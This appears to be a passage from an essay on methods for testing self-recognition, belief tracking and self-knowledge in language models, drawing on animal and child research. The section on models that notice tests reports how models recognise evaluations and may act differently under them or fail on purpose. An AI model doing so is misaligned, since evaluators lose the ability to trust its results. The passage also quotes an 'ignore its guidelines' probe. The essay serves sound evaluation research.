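De Waal applies the onion model, in which self-awareness builds up in layers, to animals. He objects to what he calls a "Big Bang" theory, in which humans and the great apes have a self-concept and nearly every other species has none. On that theory, an animal that fails the mark test should treat its reflection as another animal, and training should teach it movements but not self-recognition. De Waal's gradualism predicts orderly differences among the animals that fail, and that some will come close to passing with help. It has no level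 0, at which an animal would have no sense of itself, because every animal needs some. A monkey, for example, has to know whether a branch will carry its weight.

There is good evidence of behaviour between passing and failing the mark test. Brown capuchin monkeys fail it, but females made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflection as with an unfamiliar monkey, and males about 11 times as much. They did so the first time they saw the mirror. Some monkeys and African grey parrots can use a mirror to find hidden objects. Even a simple list of species can need more than two categories. CARTA's *Self-Recognition of Mirror Reflection*, a summary by a research centre on human origins, adds a third for "self-directed behavior" and lists rhesus monkeys under both that and "not passing".

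It is less clear that these animals are partway to self-awareness. Edison also lowered a toy behind each toddler and recorded whether the child saw it in the mirror and turned round to find it. Toddlers who turned round were no more likely to touch the mark than those who didn't. If finding things with a mirror is separate from self-recognition in toddlers, it may be in parrots too. Every finding about capuchins and parrots could then be evidence of graded skill with mirrors, which is consistent with the all-or-nothing view that a self-concept is either present or absent.

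Training could help decide between the two views, but de Waal is not entirely consistent about it. He likens trained mirror responses to a monkey typing a line of Shakespeare it was taught, which would not show literary talent. Yet in his diagram, training moves macaques towards self-recognition. The monkeys that began to inspect themselves without a reward, after weeks of training to reach for a light, fit the diagram better than the comparison.

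### What stands in for age in a model

A model has no childhood, so researchers use three substitutes for age.

| Substitute | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | In what order, and how quickly, one model acquires its abilities | Whether another training run would go the same way |
| Model size | Whether an ability needs a large model, if all the models learned from the same text | When a model learns it |
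| Release date | What the models of a given period can do | Why newer models do better |

Testing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, is the closest equivalent to retesting the same child. Unlike a toddler, a checkpoint doesn't change when someone tests it, so a researcher can give it thousands of items without practice effects. But few developers publish their checkpoints. Early checkpoints also can't follow instructions, so the test has to consist of unfinished sentences for the model to complete. Post-training then changes how the model responds to almost everything, so a jump in scores at that point may reflect a greater tendency to answer rather than a new ability.

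Comparing models of different sizes is more like testing different children once each. Release date is the weakest substitute, because size, training text, post-training and the use of reasoning traces all change together. A newer model's training text is also more likely to include descriptions of the test. Newer models are not better at everything, as Ackerman's game of hidden objects showed.

### Belief tracking during training

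In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) compared models of different sizes at different training checkpoints. They tested two model families on the 192 stories used in the study of 41 models, including the one in which Marta moves David's wine from the garage to the fridge. The Pythia models have 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and were trained on 299 billion tokens. The Olmo 2 models have 1, 7 or 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 4 to 5 trillion tokens.

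Only models that were large enough and had trained on a great deal of text succeeded. The Pythia models stayed at chance at every size, and so did the smallest Olmo model, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. The two larger Olmo models improved, but only late in pretraining, after processing far more language than a person encounters in a lifetime. The Pythia and Olmo families differ in more than the amount of training text, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. The late improvement within the larger Olmo models is better evidence that the amount matters.

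The overall scores conceal large differences between kinds of story. These are the figures for the 13-billion-parameter model, averaged over all the checkpoints tested.

| | The last sentence says what the character "thinks" | The last sentence says where the character goes or looks |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 67.5% | 29.5% |
| True belief | 50.3% | 78.1% |

As in the earlier study, "thinks" pushes the model towards the original place whether or not that is right.

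Near the end of pretraining, accuracy suddenly fell on true-belief stories with the word "thinks" and suddenly rose on false-belief stories without that word. If the model were learning to follow what David saw, accuracy should improve on both. A general shift towards answering with the original place would produce both changes, because that answer is right when David's belief is false and wrong when it is true. Part of the apparent progress on false beliefs may therefore be a stronger bias towards that answer.

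It is hard to say how sudden the change was. The scoring counts only which place is more probable, so a right answer can become wrong when the wrong place's probability rises from 48% to 52%. This threshold doesn't fully explain the abrupt change, because the average log odds, which have no such threshold, also shifted abruptly. But the gaps between checkpoints grew as training went on. If each checkpoint came after twice as much training as the last, the final gap would cover half the run, or about 2.5 trillion tokens.

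Rivière and colleagues also tested whether the model could track plain facts, with endings such as "At the end of the story, the wine was in the". It generally learned to track where the object was, and who had moved it, earlier and better than it learned to track beliefs. That is the expected order if tracking beliefs builds on tracking facts.

The model tracks David's beliefs best, but when asked who had first put the wine in the garage, it favoured Marta throughout pretraining, though it was David. This doesn't fit, because a reader normally works out David's mistake from knowing who put the wine where. Rewording the questions so that they matched more closely didn't help. The model also tended to complete "Marta thinks the wine is in the" with "garage", although she had just moved it to the fridge, and this tendency was stronger when David had the false belief. Rivière and colleagues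 suggest that the model may have a collection of overlapping sensitivities rather than a single ability to track beliefs.

Post-training improved the 13-billion-parameter model's answers to false-belief stories without "thinks". It left the effect of the verb as it was.

### How a pass mark creates a leap

A strict pass mark can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model's accuracy on single items rises evenly during training, but it passes a test only if it gets every item right. If the items are independent, its chance of passing is its accuracy raised to the power of the number of items. On a five-item test, as accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the chance of passing rises from 8% (0.6⁵) to 59% (0.9⁵).

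| Accuracy on each item | Chance of five out of five | Chance of eight out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 2% |
| 70% | 17% | 6% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% | 43% |
| 95% | 77% | 66% |

If the five items are independent, raising accuracy on each from 60% to 70% adds nine percentage points to the rate of passing all five, and raising it from 80% to 90% adds 26. In practice items are rarely independent, so the size of the effect depends on how much the errors cluster. If a model always got all five right or all five wrong, its pass rate would equal its accuracy.

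Kosinski required a model to get all eight stories right. That rule is sensible for deciding whether a finished model relies on a shortcut, but poor for dating when an ability began. In Edison's study of ten children, the average age of self-recognition differed by two months depending on whether a child had to pass once or three times in a row.

### Why models need not follow the human order

Children's stages partly follow the growth of their bodies and brains. Edison notes, for example, that nerve fibres in the frontal lobes largely lack insulation until about the middle of the second year. A model doesn't grow physically on a timetable like this, and its training can include nursery rhymes and legal contracts in the same hour. What it learns early probably depends more on how common and predictable a pattern is.

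Most of the toddlers in Edison's study recognised themselves in a mirror first, then began using words such as "me" and "mine", and later identified photographs of themselves. A language model learns to use "me" correctly from other people's sentences during pretraining, before it has any writing of its own to recognise. It can also write well about shame, which belongs to the highest of Rochat's levels of self-awareness, without any of the bodily self-awareness in the lowest ones.

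The order in which abilities appear is more informative when one task logically requires another. Working out David's false belief from the events of the story requires knowing those events. If a model answers correctly about the belief but not about the events, either it gets the belief answer some other way or the test of the events is faulty.

### A protocol for tracing an ability

An experimenter with access to checkpoints could proceed like this:

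1. Test checkpoints throughout training, and go back for more wherever a curve bends. If possible, repeat the test on a second training run that started from different random weights.
2. Give every checkpoint the same unfinished sentences, and record the probability of each answer as well as whether the likeliest one is right.
3. Include tasks that the ability should depend on, in matching words, and one equally hard task that should have nothing to do with it. If they all improve together, the model is probably just getting better at language.
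4. Draw a separate curve for each condition, such as true and false beliefs with and without "thinks".
5. Choose a pass mark before looking at the results, and report how far the date of onset moves with a looser and a stricter one.

Children can also be scored on a continuous scale. Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013) replaced the usual two containers with a sandbox, so that a child could point anywhere along it to show where a character would look for a buried object. The score is how far the child's answer shifts from where the character left the object toward where the child knows it is. Children's scores correlated with their results on the classic task, even after controlling for age.

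Tests of self-knowledge need one more step, because their correct answers change as training changes what the model can do. Suppose a model can answer 40% of a set of questions at one checkpoint and 80% at a later one, and at both it outputs "yes" whenever it is asked whether it can answer a question. Those "yes" responses are correct 40% of the time at first and 80% later, even though the model's self-knowledge hasn't improved. The experimenter therefore has to measure which questions the model can answer at each checkpoint, then compare its confidence on those with its confidence on the rest.

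## Checking a result before accepting it

Psychologists developed most of the controls described so far for animals and children, who have never read about the tests. A language model's training data very probably includes descriptions of the tests, and its developers have also trained it to describe itself in particular ways. The model may detect that it is being tested, and it is often unclear which system a result describes. Animal research offers little help with these problems, so an experimenter needs additional checks.

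### Subjects that have read about the test

In 2022 Google's chatbot LaMDA wrote to an engineer, Blake Lemoine, that being turned off would be "exactly like death" for it. When a person says something like this, it is good evidence of fear. In an essay for *Aeon* magazine, reprinted by York University's news site YFile (2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch argue that the same words from a language model are not good evidence, because its training text is full of human descriptions of feelings, including the kinds that people find believable. They call this the gaming problem, and it can arise without any intention to deceive.

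Behaviour, like words, can be imitation. Andrews and Birch describe a robot patient, built at Imperial College London to train doctors, that grimaces when someone presses too hard. The robot converts pressure into an expression copied from people, so its grimace is not evidence of pain. An octopus tending a wound doesn't raise this doubt, because it hasn't learned from human data that scientists treat wound-tending as a sign of pain.

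Andrews and Birch are concerned with sentience, where nobody can look up the right answer. Tests of self-models are often easier to protect from imitation, because the experimenter can compare the model's response with a known fact about the model. A model that has read every paper on metacognition can write convincingly about the limits of its knowledge, but it can't learn from those papers which of 50 obscure questions it will get wrong. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) point out in *Machine Psychometrics* that a model may write "I may be wrong" and still be poorly calibrated. A response is weak evidence of an ability, however human it seems, if a good writer without that ability could produce it.

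The first of two main remedies is to use new response formats and freshly generated items, so that the model can't succeed by repeating something it has read. This takes little effort and works with any model, but it protects only against familiar answers. A new story can still have a familiar structure, and later models may learn a format once researchers publish it.

The other remedy is to control what the model learns. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on five ideas of what they are, using 1,200 short dialogues for each. The researchers kept preferences, intentions, value judgments and claims about consciousness out of the dialogues, and had another model check them. If a model trained this way later shows a new preference, it didn't copy it from the dialogues. But it may have learned from the much larger pretraining text that people who think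 of themselves in a certain way tend to want certain things. Invented facts, such as the birthplaces of made-up people, avoid this problem.

A third proposal is to look for several kinds of evidence that agree. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) argues that imitating one sign of consciousness doesn't automatically produce a coherent pattern across five signs. This argument reassures me less for language models than for animals. The training text describes people whose words, choices and feelings already fit together, so a model that imitates one sign may well imitate the rest. Agreement is stronger evidence when at least one measurement doesn't depend on anything a person could have written.

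### Trained answers about the self

Post-training creates a more specific problem. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs in the training text of two families of small models. It never occurs in Pythia's pretraining text, and it occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close substitute for Olmo 2's pretraining text. In the example dialogues used for Olmo 2's post-training, it occurs about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens.

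Šekrst then asked the finished Olmo 2 assistant the same questions 25 times each. When asked whether it was conscious, it said no 23 times. When told to answer in one word without hedging, it said no 15 times and yes nine times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes 19 times. Telling the model to ignore its guidelines suggests that its usual answer is false. Asking for one word doesn't suggest this, yet it still changed many of the answers. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, the model described a human day 24 times, with details such as walks by a river.

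Šekrst concludes that these statements fail as evidence whether the model says yes or no. If developers trained a model to deny being conscious, its denial is evidence about the training, and the same would be true of a trained claim of consciousness. The tested model has only about a billion parameters, so the exact pattern may not hold for current assistants, but other models' answers also depend on context. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measured denials in 115 models and found that the best predictor of a denial late in a conversation was a denial at the start. The paper calls such denials trained misrepresentation, which goes too far for denials of consciousness because a trained answer can still be true.

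Removing a model's trained denial of experience doesn't make its reports trustworthy. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that models claimed experiences much more often when features related to deception were suppressed. The researchers argue that they didn't merely weaken the trained denials, partly because the same features affect factual accuracy. But a model with weakened denials may just repeat the human self-descriptions in its pretraining text. Researchers could check Gemma's reports of injected concepts against the concepts they had injected, but they have no known fact to check a claim of experience against.

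*The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a five-level "Mirror Test" for language models, which shows how easily a test can end up measuring post-training. At the lowest level, self-recognition, the experimenter tells the model that a friend has asked it to meet for coffee tomorrow and asks how it responds. If the model hedges or explains that it can't come, it is counted as recognising that it is an AI.

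A model could pass by repeating a stock sentence about having no body, or by hedging the way a person with a busy week might. It could also fail by answering "Sure, what time?" because it reasonably assumed the user wanted help replying to a friend.

A better version would ask about something that is true of the model in some runs and false in others. For example, the experimenter could ask the model to remind the user of something in tomorrow's conversation. In half the runs, the model would have a notes file that carries over to new conversations. A model that agrees only when it has the file is using information about itself, while one that always replies that it has no memory is repeating what it learned to say. Sahoo and colleagues' highest level is closer to this because it compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with what it does.

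### Which system has the ability

An experiment on a language model, unlike one on a chimpanzee, has at least four possible subjects, and a result can be true of one and false of another.

| Possible subject | What defines it | How to test whether the result belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The stored numbers, whatever text they process | Repeat the test without the chat format, and with the model playing other characters |
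| One conversation | The text in the context window | Repeat the test in a new conversation |
| The assistant character | The manner and self-descriptions that post-training makes the default | Have the same weights play someone else |
| The whole system | The model with its tools, notes and other software | Take away the notes or tools |

Šekrst found the clearest split between the weights and the assistant. Without the chat format's role markers, most of the trained self-description disappeared and the models behaved much more like their base versions. The finding that a model describes itself as an AI may therefore be true of the assistant but not of the weights. Own-text recognition can also differ between personas. Llama labeled summaries as its own when it had written them as a librarian, but not when it had written them as a pirate.

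Šekrst compares the model to an actor who says she is Danish in the third act of *Hamlet* and not Danish when she goes home. The actor's life offstage determines which answer is true, but on Šekrst's view a language model has nothing comparable outside its performance. One could reply that "I" in an assistant's message refers to the deployed system, whatever that system says about itself. Šekrst doesn't try to refute this. Even if the reply is right, the rest of the sentence can still describe the system incorrectly.

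The whole system may succeed at a task that the model alone fails. In an example from Van Duijn and colleagues, models that had failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi played reasonably once researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. Meertens and colleagues make the same point about groups, arguing that testing one drone reveals little about what a swarm can do.

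It is also unclear how long a subject lasts. *When Should We Protect AI?* treats each deployed version as the subject and a major update as possibly a new one, which is a sensible default for test results too. Birch thinks users are under an illusion when they feel they are talking to one lasting individual, while *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* disputes this. An experimenter can leave the dispute unsettled but has to report the exact version, the system prompt, the tools and whether anything carried over between conversations.

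### Models that notice the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time, but unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% of interactions to 2.3%. Someone who only searched the models' text for such mentions would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests less often.

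A detection rate can also mislead, because a model that calls everything a test will detect every test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) therefore showed 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript and used the share of "test" answers as the transcript's score. They calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. This measure, known as AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three closed model families. Models released since then can probably tell the difference at least as well.

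Some of what looks like awareness of testing may be sensitivity to style. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that every judge was more likely to classify a conversation as real use if a Claude model had written the assistant's side. Questions that worked well for one judge could work badly for another. The method shows what a model can do when someone raises the subject, not whether it would consider the subject unprompted. It also assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

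*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

How much it matters that a model notices a self-model test depends on how the test is scored. The model can easily change what it says about itself, and it can fail on purpose, but it can't as easily produce a correct pattern of choices that depends on information it lacks. For instance, a model that notices an opt-out test may become more careful overall, but noticing the test won't tell it which questions it can answer. Recognising the *kind* of test is a separate problem because the model may then give a standard answer, as Claude mistakenly did on an altered false-belief story.

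An experimenter can check whether a model behaves differently when tested by placing the same choice in an ordinary task and in an obvious test, then comparing the results. Afterwards, a fresh copy of the model can judge whether each transcript looks like a test, so that the question doesn't influence the original answers. Researchers have also edited activations to make models behave more as they do in real use. This changes the model being tested, so the experiment needs a control edit of the same size.

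### When a failure misleads

A system can also score low for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure always means inability.

A model can fail a test because of the response format. Hu and Frank asked models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and had them reply with a number. They also measured which sentence the models assigned a higher probability. The second method often gave better results, because a model can follow a rule of grammar without being able to answer questions about it. Similarly, a model might distinguish its own text from others' internally but be unable to say which is which.

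People often get more help than models do. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples to make up for this, they did as well as people or better. The amount of computation before an answer also matters. One experimental model can repeat its internal calculation before it answers. When asked what was "too big" for some mason jars, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and correctly switched to "glow sticks" after more. Post-training can also hide an ability if it teaches a model to refuse or to deny having that ability.

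Some tests use a sense or a setting that doesn't suit the subject. Meertens and colleagues note that social birds such as crows and solitary animals such as octopuses need different tests of awareness, because different information matters to them. A model that rarely handles pictures may fail a visual mirror test for the same reason a dog does. A test based on files or messages would suit it better.

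The answer key may be wrong as well. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* reports that 117 people who answered questions from nine benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgments, agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a task about whether remarks were supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants gave ratings on a slider instead of choosing an option, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a model marked wrong on such items may be answering as most people would.

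### Strict controls and human standards

These false negatives are examples of a wider complaint, that researchers hold models to standards they don't apply to people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls one version of this "anthropofabulation", comparing nonhumans with an inflated idea of what humans can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of demanding near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's mistakes as slips. Millière and Rathkopf also describe "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it uses a different method from ours. Someone who assumes this would wrongly conclude that a model can't add because its method is unfamiliar, even if the method is general.

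There is also a strong case for strict controls. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that behavioural signs of consciousness need calibrating against known cases, and there is no confirmed case of a conscious AI. A researcher who relaxes the controls therefore cannot independently check whether the test now produces false positives.

I think the two sides are mostly compatible. A control for question length or style only rules out another cause of the score, and doesn't require a model to think like a person. The charge of chauvinism is also weaker for self-models than for addition, because a claim about a self-model is partly a claim about what information the model uses. A model that predicts its mistakes from question length alone isn't using information about itself, even if its predictions are accurate.

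The complaint does justify giving people the same test under the same conditions, including every control. If most people also fail a control, a model's failure on it can't show that the model lacks something people have. Researchers can also calibrate a test of self-models by training one model to have a particular piece of self-knowledge, training another without it, and checking whether the test distinguishes them. They can't calibrate tests of consciousness this way.

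### Auditing a score of 45 out of 50

Suppose a study reports that a chat model "has an accurate self-model of its abilities" because it correctly answered 45 of 50 questions about what it can do. The researchers made the 50 questions from five templates, filling in each one ten times with different details, such as the sound or website.

| Template | Right answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Can you hear this sound? | No | 10 of 10 |
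| Can you pick up this object? | No | 10 of 10 |
| Will you remember this in a new conversation? | No | 10 of 10 |
| Can you open this website? | No | 9 of 10 |
| Can you read this attached file? | Yes | 6 of 10 |

A program that always answers "no" would get 40 of the 50 questions right, or 80%. The model got 97.5% of the questions whose answer was "no" right and 60% of those whose answer was "yes", so its balanced accuracy is about 79%, compared with 50% for the program. That whole advantage comes from six correct answers to questions from one template.

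The 50 answers are also not 50 separate pieces of evidence. A model that has learned to say it can't hear will probably get all ten sound questions right for the same reason. Suppose a larger pilot study, with many templates of this kind, found a correlation of 0.5 between answers to questions from the same template. The number of independent questions that would carry the same information is

effective number = questions ÷ (1 + (questions per template − 1) × correlation)

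or 50 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 50 ÷ 5.5, which is about nine. If all 50 questions were independent, the 95% interval around the score of 90% would run from about 79% to 96%. With nine, it runs from roughly 58% to 98%, which easily includes the 80% that the program gets. Asking every question 20 times would produce 1,000 answers but still only five templates. Writing 50 different templates would help much more.

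Next, another company's model should answer the same questions about "a chat assistant that can read attached files". If it gets 44 right, general knowledge about chatbots is enough to explain the result. Finally, the researchers should give the original model a web browser in half the runs and take away its ability to read files in the other half. If its answers change to match its new set of abilities, the whole system has a modest self-model, even if the model learns about its tools by reading a list of them. As it stands, the study shows that the model usually denies having abilities that chatbots usually lack.

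### A checklist for reading a study

The first six checks usually need only the published study, and the others may need new experiments.

1. Write down what the model actually did, and compare it with the conclusion. A correct choice is not yet a general ability, and a general ability is not yet a self-model.
2. Identify the subject, including the version, system prompt, character, tools and memory. Don't extend the result to a different one.
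3. Work out what the laziest strategies would score, such as always saying "no" or always choosing the better text.
4. Count the independent items. Look for shared templates, and treat repeated answers to one question as one item.
5. Find out how many prompts, layers or settings the researchers tried, and whether they chose the best one before or after seeing the results.
6. Ask whether the model could have produced the answer from its training text, or from what post-training taught it to say about itself.
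7. Compare the model with an outsider that has the same text, preferably a closely related model. If the outsider does as well, there is no evidence of privileged access.
8. Change the fact about the model that the test is supposed to measure, and keep the wording the same. The response should change with it.
9. Put the same choice in an ordinary task, and see whether the result depends on the model recognising a test.
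10. If the model failed, try an easier response format, the instructions and practice that people received, more room to reason, and a sense or setting that suits it.
11. Give people the same items and controls, and correct the answer key if they reasonably disagree with it.
12. Look for a replication with new items by another group, especially if the conclusion depends on one model or one prompt.
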